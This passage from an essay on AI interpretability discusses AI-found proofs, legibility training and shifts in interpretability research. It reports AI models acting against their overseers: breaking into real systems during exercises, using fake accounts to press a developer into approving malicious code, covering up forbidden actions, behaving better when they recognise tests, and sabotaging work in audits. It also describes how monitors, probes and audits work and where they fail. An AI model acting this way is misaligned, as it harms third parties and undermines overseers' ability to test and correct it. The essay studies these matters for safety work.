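In 2025 Kim, Hewitt, Nanda and colleagues proposed a more general version, which they called *agentic interpretability*. The model talks with a person, estimates what she already knows and adapts its explanations to her. She asks questions and gradually understands the model better. Kim and colleagues compared the model to a teacher whose success depends on how much the student understands.

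Their paper proposes this approach but doesn't test it. They acknowledge that conversation is likely to give a less complete account than a systematic study of the model's internals, and that it is a poor choice when the model may be deceptive. It is also hard to evaluate, because each person's replies shape the lesson, so no two people get the same one. A sensible test would have the student predict new cases after the conversation, without the teacher's help, and compare her predictions with those of someone who had spent as long reading the model's ordinary answers.

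The student also needs a way to catch a teacher's mistakes. The verbalizers that describe activations in fluent prose often invent details, and a conversational teacher could do the same. In mathematics, the student can at least check whether a result is true before trying to understand it.

### Checking a result and understanding it

A polynomial map takes a few numbers and returns others, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes a small region around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible locally, meaning no two points close together end up in the same place. The *Jacobian conjecture* was that every such map over the complex numbers is also reversible as a whole.

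In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in three dimensions, which he announced in a casual post on X (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). The map sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

(1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy)
y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy)
2x − 3x²y − x³z

A short calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map is locally reversible. But it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For the second point, the last line gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also confirmed it with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), and other computer checks appeared on the day of the announcement.

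The conjecture was therefore false, but the formula didn't show why. Three polynomials of degree seven have 360 coefficients in total, while the determinant could have about 1,300 non-constant terms, all of which must cancel. The mathematician Terence Tao set out to explain this coincidence in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new.

Tao's explanation, which draws on work others had done since the announcement, starts with multiplication. Take a linear polynomial L and a quadratic polynomial Q, and multiply them to get a cubic. Someone who sees only the cubic can't tell which L and Q produced it, because a typical cubic has three linear factors and any of them could have been L. The three points above correspond to the three ways of splitting the cubic

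t(s − t/2)(s + t/2)

into a linear and a quadratic factor. Now suppose she already knows L and Q approximately. If L's root is well away from Q's roots, only one of the three splittings is close to what she expects, so she can recover L and Q exactly. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not as a whole.

The pairs (L, Q) don't yet form an ordinary three-dimensional space, which the conjecture requires. Tao imposes two conditions on them, one of which prevents L and Q from sharing a root. If the other is chosen correctly, polynomial formulas turn the remaining pairs into ordinary three-dimensional space, and the map becomes Alpöge's up to trivial changes. Tao verifies this last step with coordinates but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it. Readers of his explanation can still see where the three points come from and ask new questions, such as whether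 products of other polynomials give more counterexamples.

The *Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture*, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, needed a much longer argument. It concerns polynomials of degree d that take values between 0 and 1 and have any number of yes-or-no variables. A variable's influence is roughly how much the polynomial changes on average when that variable flips. The conjecture is that if the polynomial is not nearly constant, some variable has an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of d, no matter how many variables there are.

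People understood what would follow from the conjecture long before anyone could prove it. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can find the polynomial's most influential variable, read it, and repeat until the polynomial is nearly constant. A quantum computer therefore can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer. Swayne (2026) sums this up in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* by saying that such an advantage requires structure in the input.

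In autumn 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the conjecture. The proof gives an influence of about 1/d⁶. According to the Ukrainian news report *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (InternetUA, 2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day and then improved it twice. Each version passed a check in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules.

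In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof, and joked that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. He believed the proof because it had a Lean certificate and because experts had gone over it and understood it. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan had already written an exposition for other mathematicians. According to InternetUA, these four had earlier proved a special case of the conjecture, so they were unusually well prepared to learn from the proof.

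The certificate gave Aaronson a reason to believe the theorem without reading the proof, while the exposition gives readers a chance to learn the method and perhaps use it on another problem. The Jacobian counterexample was so easy to check that a certificate added little, but explaining it still took separate effort.

Other proofs are much further from anyone's understanding. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about which problems are hard even to solve approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and she described the central construction as "some alien craziness". But she made progress by asking OpenAI's model Astra to assemble claims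 scattered through the text. She still suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

In November, Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take a person about 600 eight-hour days to read at one line per second. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to take years to rebuild the ideas in a form they can explain. He also notes that people have retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, but so far none that had one.

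Some mathematicians think that knowing a result is true without understanding it defeats the purpose of their work. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medallists issued a declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem usually came with new ideas, which other mathematicians discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that nobody will have time for this process if AI rapidly supplies true-or-false verdicts.

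Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to work through AI proofs in the same way. That is plausible for the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, which four people explained within weeks, but it is less clear who would do so for hundreds of results released on one day.

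### Answers written to be checked

Lean can certify a proof that people can't read, so an AI system has no incentive to write readable proofs unless its training rewards them. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to write readable solutions to school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether a solution was correct. A larger model earned rewards for solutions that the verifier accepted, which had to be correct when it played the "helpful prover" and wrong when it played the "sneaky prover". The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

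They also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. After a model was trained with rewards only for correct answers, people made nearly twice as many mistakes judging its solutions as they had before the training. Training with the verifier made the helpful prover's solutions easier for people to judge, but it also made the sneaky prover's wrong solutions harder to catch. Writing that is easier to follow can also be more persuasive when it is wrong, and the method relies on the verifier continuing to catch the sneaky prover's errors.

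The model trained to write checkable solutions wrote more clearly, but its accuracy improved only about half as much as that of the model trained just to be right. The researchers called this a legibility tax. They needed problems with known answers to train the verifier, so the tax could be quite different in research mathematics. In some cases it might be better to work on legibility only after the discovery. One model could find a proof in whatever way works best, and another could rewrite it for people, with Lean checking that the new version still proves the theorem.

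### Whether machines owe us an explanation

Physics has no equivalent of Lean for deciding whether a theory is true of the world, though experiments can test its predictions. Mario Krenn, a Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers to soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand. According to Newsroom America, he finds this unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he thinks new tools, possibly also based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

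Krenn and colleagues argued that a machine that understands something should be able to pass it on to a person. The physicist Matthew Schwartz replies in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022) that people should expect less. He writes that nobody expects a person to teach calculus to a cat, and asks why a machine should be able to explain everything to us. He looks forward to reading research by AI systems even when he can't follow it, and compares this to admiring an athlete.

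Schwartz bases much of his argument on size, comparing the number of parameters in language models with the number of synapses in animal brains. He concludes that any hope of understanding AI will fade as models grow. But larger models don't necessarily produce results that are harder to understand. The Jacobian counterexample came from one of the most capable models available, and its explanation relies largely on multiplying two polynomials. His comparison of people with cats is also doubtful, since people have writing, notation and teachers. The open question behind Explanatory Optimism is whether these are enough.

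Schwartz's example from particle physics is stronger. Physicists identify top quarks, which decay almost immediately, from the particles they leave behind. The traditional method looks for known signs, such as evidence of a W boson. Neural networks trained on simulated data do significantly better. Researchers can extract a few simple measurements from a network and understand those, but Schwartz says the network always outperforms the measurements alone. He thinks the network's value lies in the part they can't extract.

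Physicists might still learn a new measurement from such a network, as the grandmasters learned a new plan, and keep using the network for the rest. How much this matters depends on what they want. Someone counting top quarks needs an accurate detector, while someone with Krenn's goal needs to know what the remaining advantage consists of. It may be a large number of small corrections with no simple principle behind them.

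Carter argues in *The Legibility Problem* (2026) that people will need some understanding even if they care only about results, because a discovery has to pass through laboratories, clinics and regulators before it is useful. How much understanding they need varies. Millions of people take the diabetes drug metformin although nobody fully understands how it works. But metformin came out of a long series of human experiments, and Carter warns that discoveries by AI systems may have no such history. He proposes building separate systems that explain findings rather than make them. Moshkovitz was already using Astra in roughly this way when she asked it what the Unique Games paper claimed.

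## Decisions made with partial understanding

A company that has trained a new AI model has to decide whether to release it, what to let it do and how closely to watch it. Nobody fully understands these models, and the company can't wait years for an explanation, so it decides with the understanding it has. In 2025 and 2026, two of the best-known interpretability teams changed their aims accordingly.

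### What Nanda's team gave up

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to work towards a near-complete account of a model's mechanisms. One hope was that reverse-engineering a whole model would let researchers say for certain that it contained no deception. In December 2025 the team announced that it had moved to *pragmatic interpretability*, which means working directly on problems that matter for safety and measuring the results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wrote that progress towards the earlier aim had been disappointing, both in his team and elsewhere. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, which is large models carrying out long tasks in complicated environments. In an interview that year, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said he saw no realistic way to understand models well enough to give the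 robust guarantees some people want.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained that he was influenced by Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had tested the model for *misalignment*, meaning aims or behaviour that conflict with what its developers intend, and the model scored 0%. But it was also much better than earlier models at recognising a test. Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. The tests would show misbehaviour in only 0.5% of cases, a twentieth of the real rate.

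Anthropic's researchers subtracted the model's activations for a prompt such as "you are talking to a real user" from its activations for one such as "you're in a test", and steered the model away from the resulting direction during the tests. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could resume measuring its behaviour. Nanda pointed out that a subtraction anyone could do had been enough, and that years of work on reverse engineering had contributed almost nothing to the result.

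The case supports only a limited conclusion about the model's safety. If the altered model misbehaves more, the change may have revealed how the model usually behaves, or it may only have disrupted the model. Comparing the result with the effect of a random direction helps distinguish these explanations. If the altered model doesn't misbehave more, it may still represent the test in a way that v doesn't capture. Nanda later raised a similar doubt about the blackmail experiment with the Jacobian lens.

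To avoid work that looks like progress and isn't, his team now proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Choose a "North Star", a goal that would make advanced AI safer. One example is to stop future models from believing that they are being tested.
2. Find a *proxy task*, something researchers can measure on today's models that should track progress towards that goal.
3. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, training a probe or adding a direction to the activations.
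4. Develop a new method only if those fail.

A proxy task might be to discover the goal of a model that other researchers have trained to hide it, or to predict which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The team still allows curiosity-driven research, but aims to stop after two weeks and look for a task that would test whether the findings are true and useful.

Nanda's team spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders, and he doesn't think he learned much from it. The team learned more when it tried the autoencoders on tasks. They were useful for finding explanations that nobody had thought of, but probes and simple steering worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

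The forum post *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging interpretability by whether a chosen measure improves. The Sonnet case shows why this could be a problem, since subtracting v can change a test score even if nobody knows what v represents. Nanda's sensible safeguard is to choose proxies that track the real goal, but when the goal concerns future models, nobody can yet check how closely a proxy tracks it.

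### New priorities at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that the text models write has become a poorer guide to their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its steps. The team therefore wants to improve *white-box* monitoring, which inspects a model's activations, to catch what *black-box* monitoring of its text may miss. Another reason is that people need to find out why Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover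 up forbidden actions.

The team still does basic science on how models think and how training in one situation affects behaviour in others, partly because Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's update therefore changes the order of the team's work more than its view of what people could eventually understand.

### The case for reverse engineering

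Others still pursue the more ambitious aim. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Eric Ho, argues that engineers should be able to find, trace and fix faults in a neural network as they do in ordinary software. Ho's example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it flatter people excessively. Before the release, OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that something felt "off", but they had no way to diagnose it, and a probe for flattery would have helped only if they already suspected flattery.

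Ho gives several reasons for optimism. Researchers can observe and alter everything in a model, and biologists have made great progress with far less access to what they study. Models also contain orderly structures that nobody put there. For example, Goodfire could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. AI agents can take over much of the labour. Ho also guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time, so a few disappointing years might be weak evidence about what is possible.

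Access is the weakest of these reasons, since researchers in the microprocessor experiment also had complete access. The number of researchers is a stronger reason, and newer evidence has strengthened the case for attempting full reverse engineering. In the essay that began the dispute over legible neurons, Cammarata argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons and circuits directly, with agents running experiments at scale, instead of first training a second network to untangle it. If that works, full reverse engineering would take much less work than it seemed to when Nanda's team changed course. So far, this approach has sped up labelling the parts more than explaining how they combine.

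The two approaches also suit different deadlines. Anthropic answered a question it had at the time by steering Sonnet 4.5. A method for tracing any fault to its cause would be much more useful, but it may come too late for many of the decisions.

### Faults that have already appeared

Some decisions need far less understanding than others, and mistakes are easier to notice in some than in others.

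| Decision | What the interpreter needs to know | How she would learn that she was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How to repair a fault | What caused this behaviour | The fault comes back |
| Whether to stop what a model is doing | Whether a known problem is present now | Someone finds a missed case or a false alarm |
| Whether to use a model for something new | What it will do in conditions nobody has tested | It does something unexpected |
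| Whether to give a model serious power | Whether it has a harmful goal that it hides | Perhaps only when it acts on the goal |

Partial understanding is easiest to tolerate in repair, because the behaviour already exists and can be studied. When natural language autoencoders pointed to Russian in the Claude Opus 4.6 audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could search the training data and find the mistranslated examples.

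The causes are often less clear-cut. In the summer of 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model's usual safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

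Anthropic had meanwhile found its own cases, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during exercises that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search. AI agents first went through about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. They missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and a fourth incident emerged only when staff were collecting material for METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

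That search did not require understanding the models' internals, but explaining the incidents did, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and it matters whether they believed it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor security and two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models, so it knew about them in general terms, but it did not foresee where they would cause harm.

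A rough diagnosis can nevertheless justify action, even without a detailed account of a model's internal mechanisms. For example, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that after the recent incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards.

### Watching for a known problem

Monitoring a model requires less understanding than explaining it. An interpreter needs only a signal that correlates with the problem, even if she doesn't know how the model produces it. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective.

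The January 2026 issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, reports that combining probes with separate classifier models makes misuse detection much cheaper and also reduces errors. For example, suppose 1,000 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and a probe flags 99% of these but also 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 990 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. On its own, the probe would be useless for blocking people, because over 99% of its alarms would be false. But a slower classifier could then check about 101,000 conversations instead of 10 million and dismiss most of the false alarms, though the ten harmful conversations the probe missed would remain undetected.

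Probes for misuse are easier to train because researchers can collect plenty of labelled examples, such as requests for help with a weapon. They have few real examples of a model secretly planning sabotage, and a probe trained on invented ones may respond to signs that they are invented. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese summary of Lindsey's update, says that Anthropic doesn't consider white-box monitoring reliable enough to be a main defence, though it already catches some problems that black-box methods miss.

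Black-box methods are meanwhile getting weaker. Usually, one AI model monitors another by reading its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties this monitoring depends on are declining in the models AISI tests before release.

### Predicting unfamiliar thoughts

In a forum post on datasets, testingthewaters proposes that an explanation of a model should let you predict what the model will do better than reading the prompt does. The explanation should also work on unusual inputs, such as random gibberish, attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and invented systems whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. Gao and colleagues' account of the bracket circuit met a standard like this, but the descriptions of activations that Karvonen and colleagues tested did not.

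In October 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, renewed a broader objection. He argued that finding familiar concepts inside a model is far from enough to predict the thoughts it has that a person wouldn't. An interpreter might correctly label the concepts "user", "approval" and "shutdown" and still have no idea what a far more capable model would conclude from them in situations no person has faced. Similarly, knowing the words a chess player uses doesn't let you predict her next move, especially if she is much better than you.

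People have understood processing that is unlike their own, such as how models add numbers using rotations and track character counts along a curve. Grandmasters learned to predict some of AlphaZero's stranger moves. So being unlike human thought is not in itself a barrier to being understood. But in all these cases the researchers knew what task the system was performing and could check their account against many examples. The same limit applies to Goodfire's work on Evo 2. Ho hopes it will lead to biology that nobody knows yet, but the tree of life was easy to recognise in the activations because biologists had already drawn it.

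Nanda's approach suggests another answer, which is to accept most of the objection and keep monitoring anyway. A monitor that catches half of a model's harmful plans is worth having even if no one could have imagined the other half. I think this is a sound defence of monitoring, but it doesn't help with a decision that is safe only if the model never has a harmful thought its interpreters didn't expect.

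### Trust based on tested behaviour

Another view is that people can trust a model without reading its thoughts, just as they trust pilots and surgeons because of their training and records. Behavioural tests also avoid the disputes about features and rival explanations, and they work whether or not a model has alien concepts. For example, AISI discovered what Mythos 5 would do by giving it a task and watching.

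Statistics can say how much a clean record is worth. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

so 10,000 clean trials make a failure rate above 0.03% unlikely. At that rate a model could still fail 300 times in a million uses, which might be acceptable in a translation service and disastrous in a power station.

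The calculation assumes that the uses resemble the trials, so it puts no limit on how often a model fails under conditions the trials never included, such as a real opportunity to escape supervision. The problem is worse if the model can tell tests from ordinary use, because every test then differs from real use in a way that matters. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 on the same kind of exercise. The improvement may come from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated, and the behaviour looks the same in both cases.

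Better tests can narrow the gap in understanding. The May and June issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that replaying real conversations and simulating a model's actual use measure misbehaviour more accurately. But it also reports that models score as safer after training on texts about how evaluations work, so publishing a description of a test may eventually make the test less reliable. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to do well on standard alignment tests.

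### Ruling out hidden goals

A model with a hidden goal would have a reason to behave well until it could act on the goal, so good behaviour is weak evidence against one. How weak depends on how often such a model would pass an audit. Let p be the chance, before the audit, that the model has a hidden goal, and m the chance that a model with one would pass. If models without one always pass, then

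P(hidden goal | pass) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 10%. An audit that catches nine in ten hidden goals (m = 0.1) lowers the chance to 1.1%. In the trial with Claude Haiku 3.5, agents with a natural language autoencoder but no training data found the planted motive at most 15% of the time. An audit that catches 15% of hidden goals (m = 0.85) would lower the chance only to 8.6%. Real audits combine several methods and do better on obvious cases. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes one exercise in which auditors caught the models that sabotaged work openly, but only because people read the transcripts. Automated agents working alone missed the subtler sabotage.

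Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) attempts the full argument for the company's own models. It concludes that they are "very unlikely" to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects them across situations. Four arguments support this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the way the company trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely", provided they don't all fail for the same reason. Models that recognise tests could weaken at least two of the arguments at once, and the report's limitations include the possibility that models do this more often than Anthropic believes.

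In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

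Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. An evaluator can judge what a model can't do without knowing its goals, so partial understanding could support this conclusion. The conclusion applies only to models with those limits, and Anthropic warns in its own report that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.
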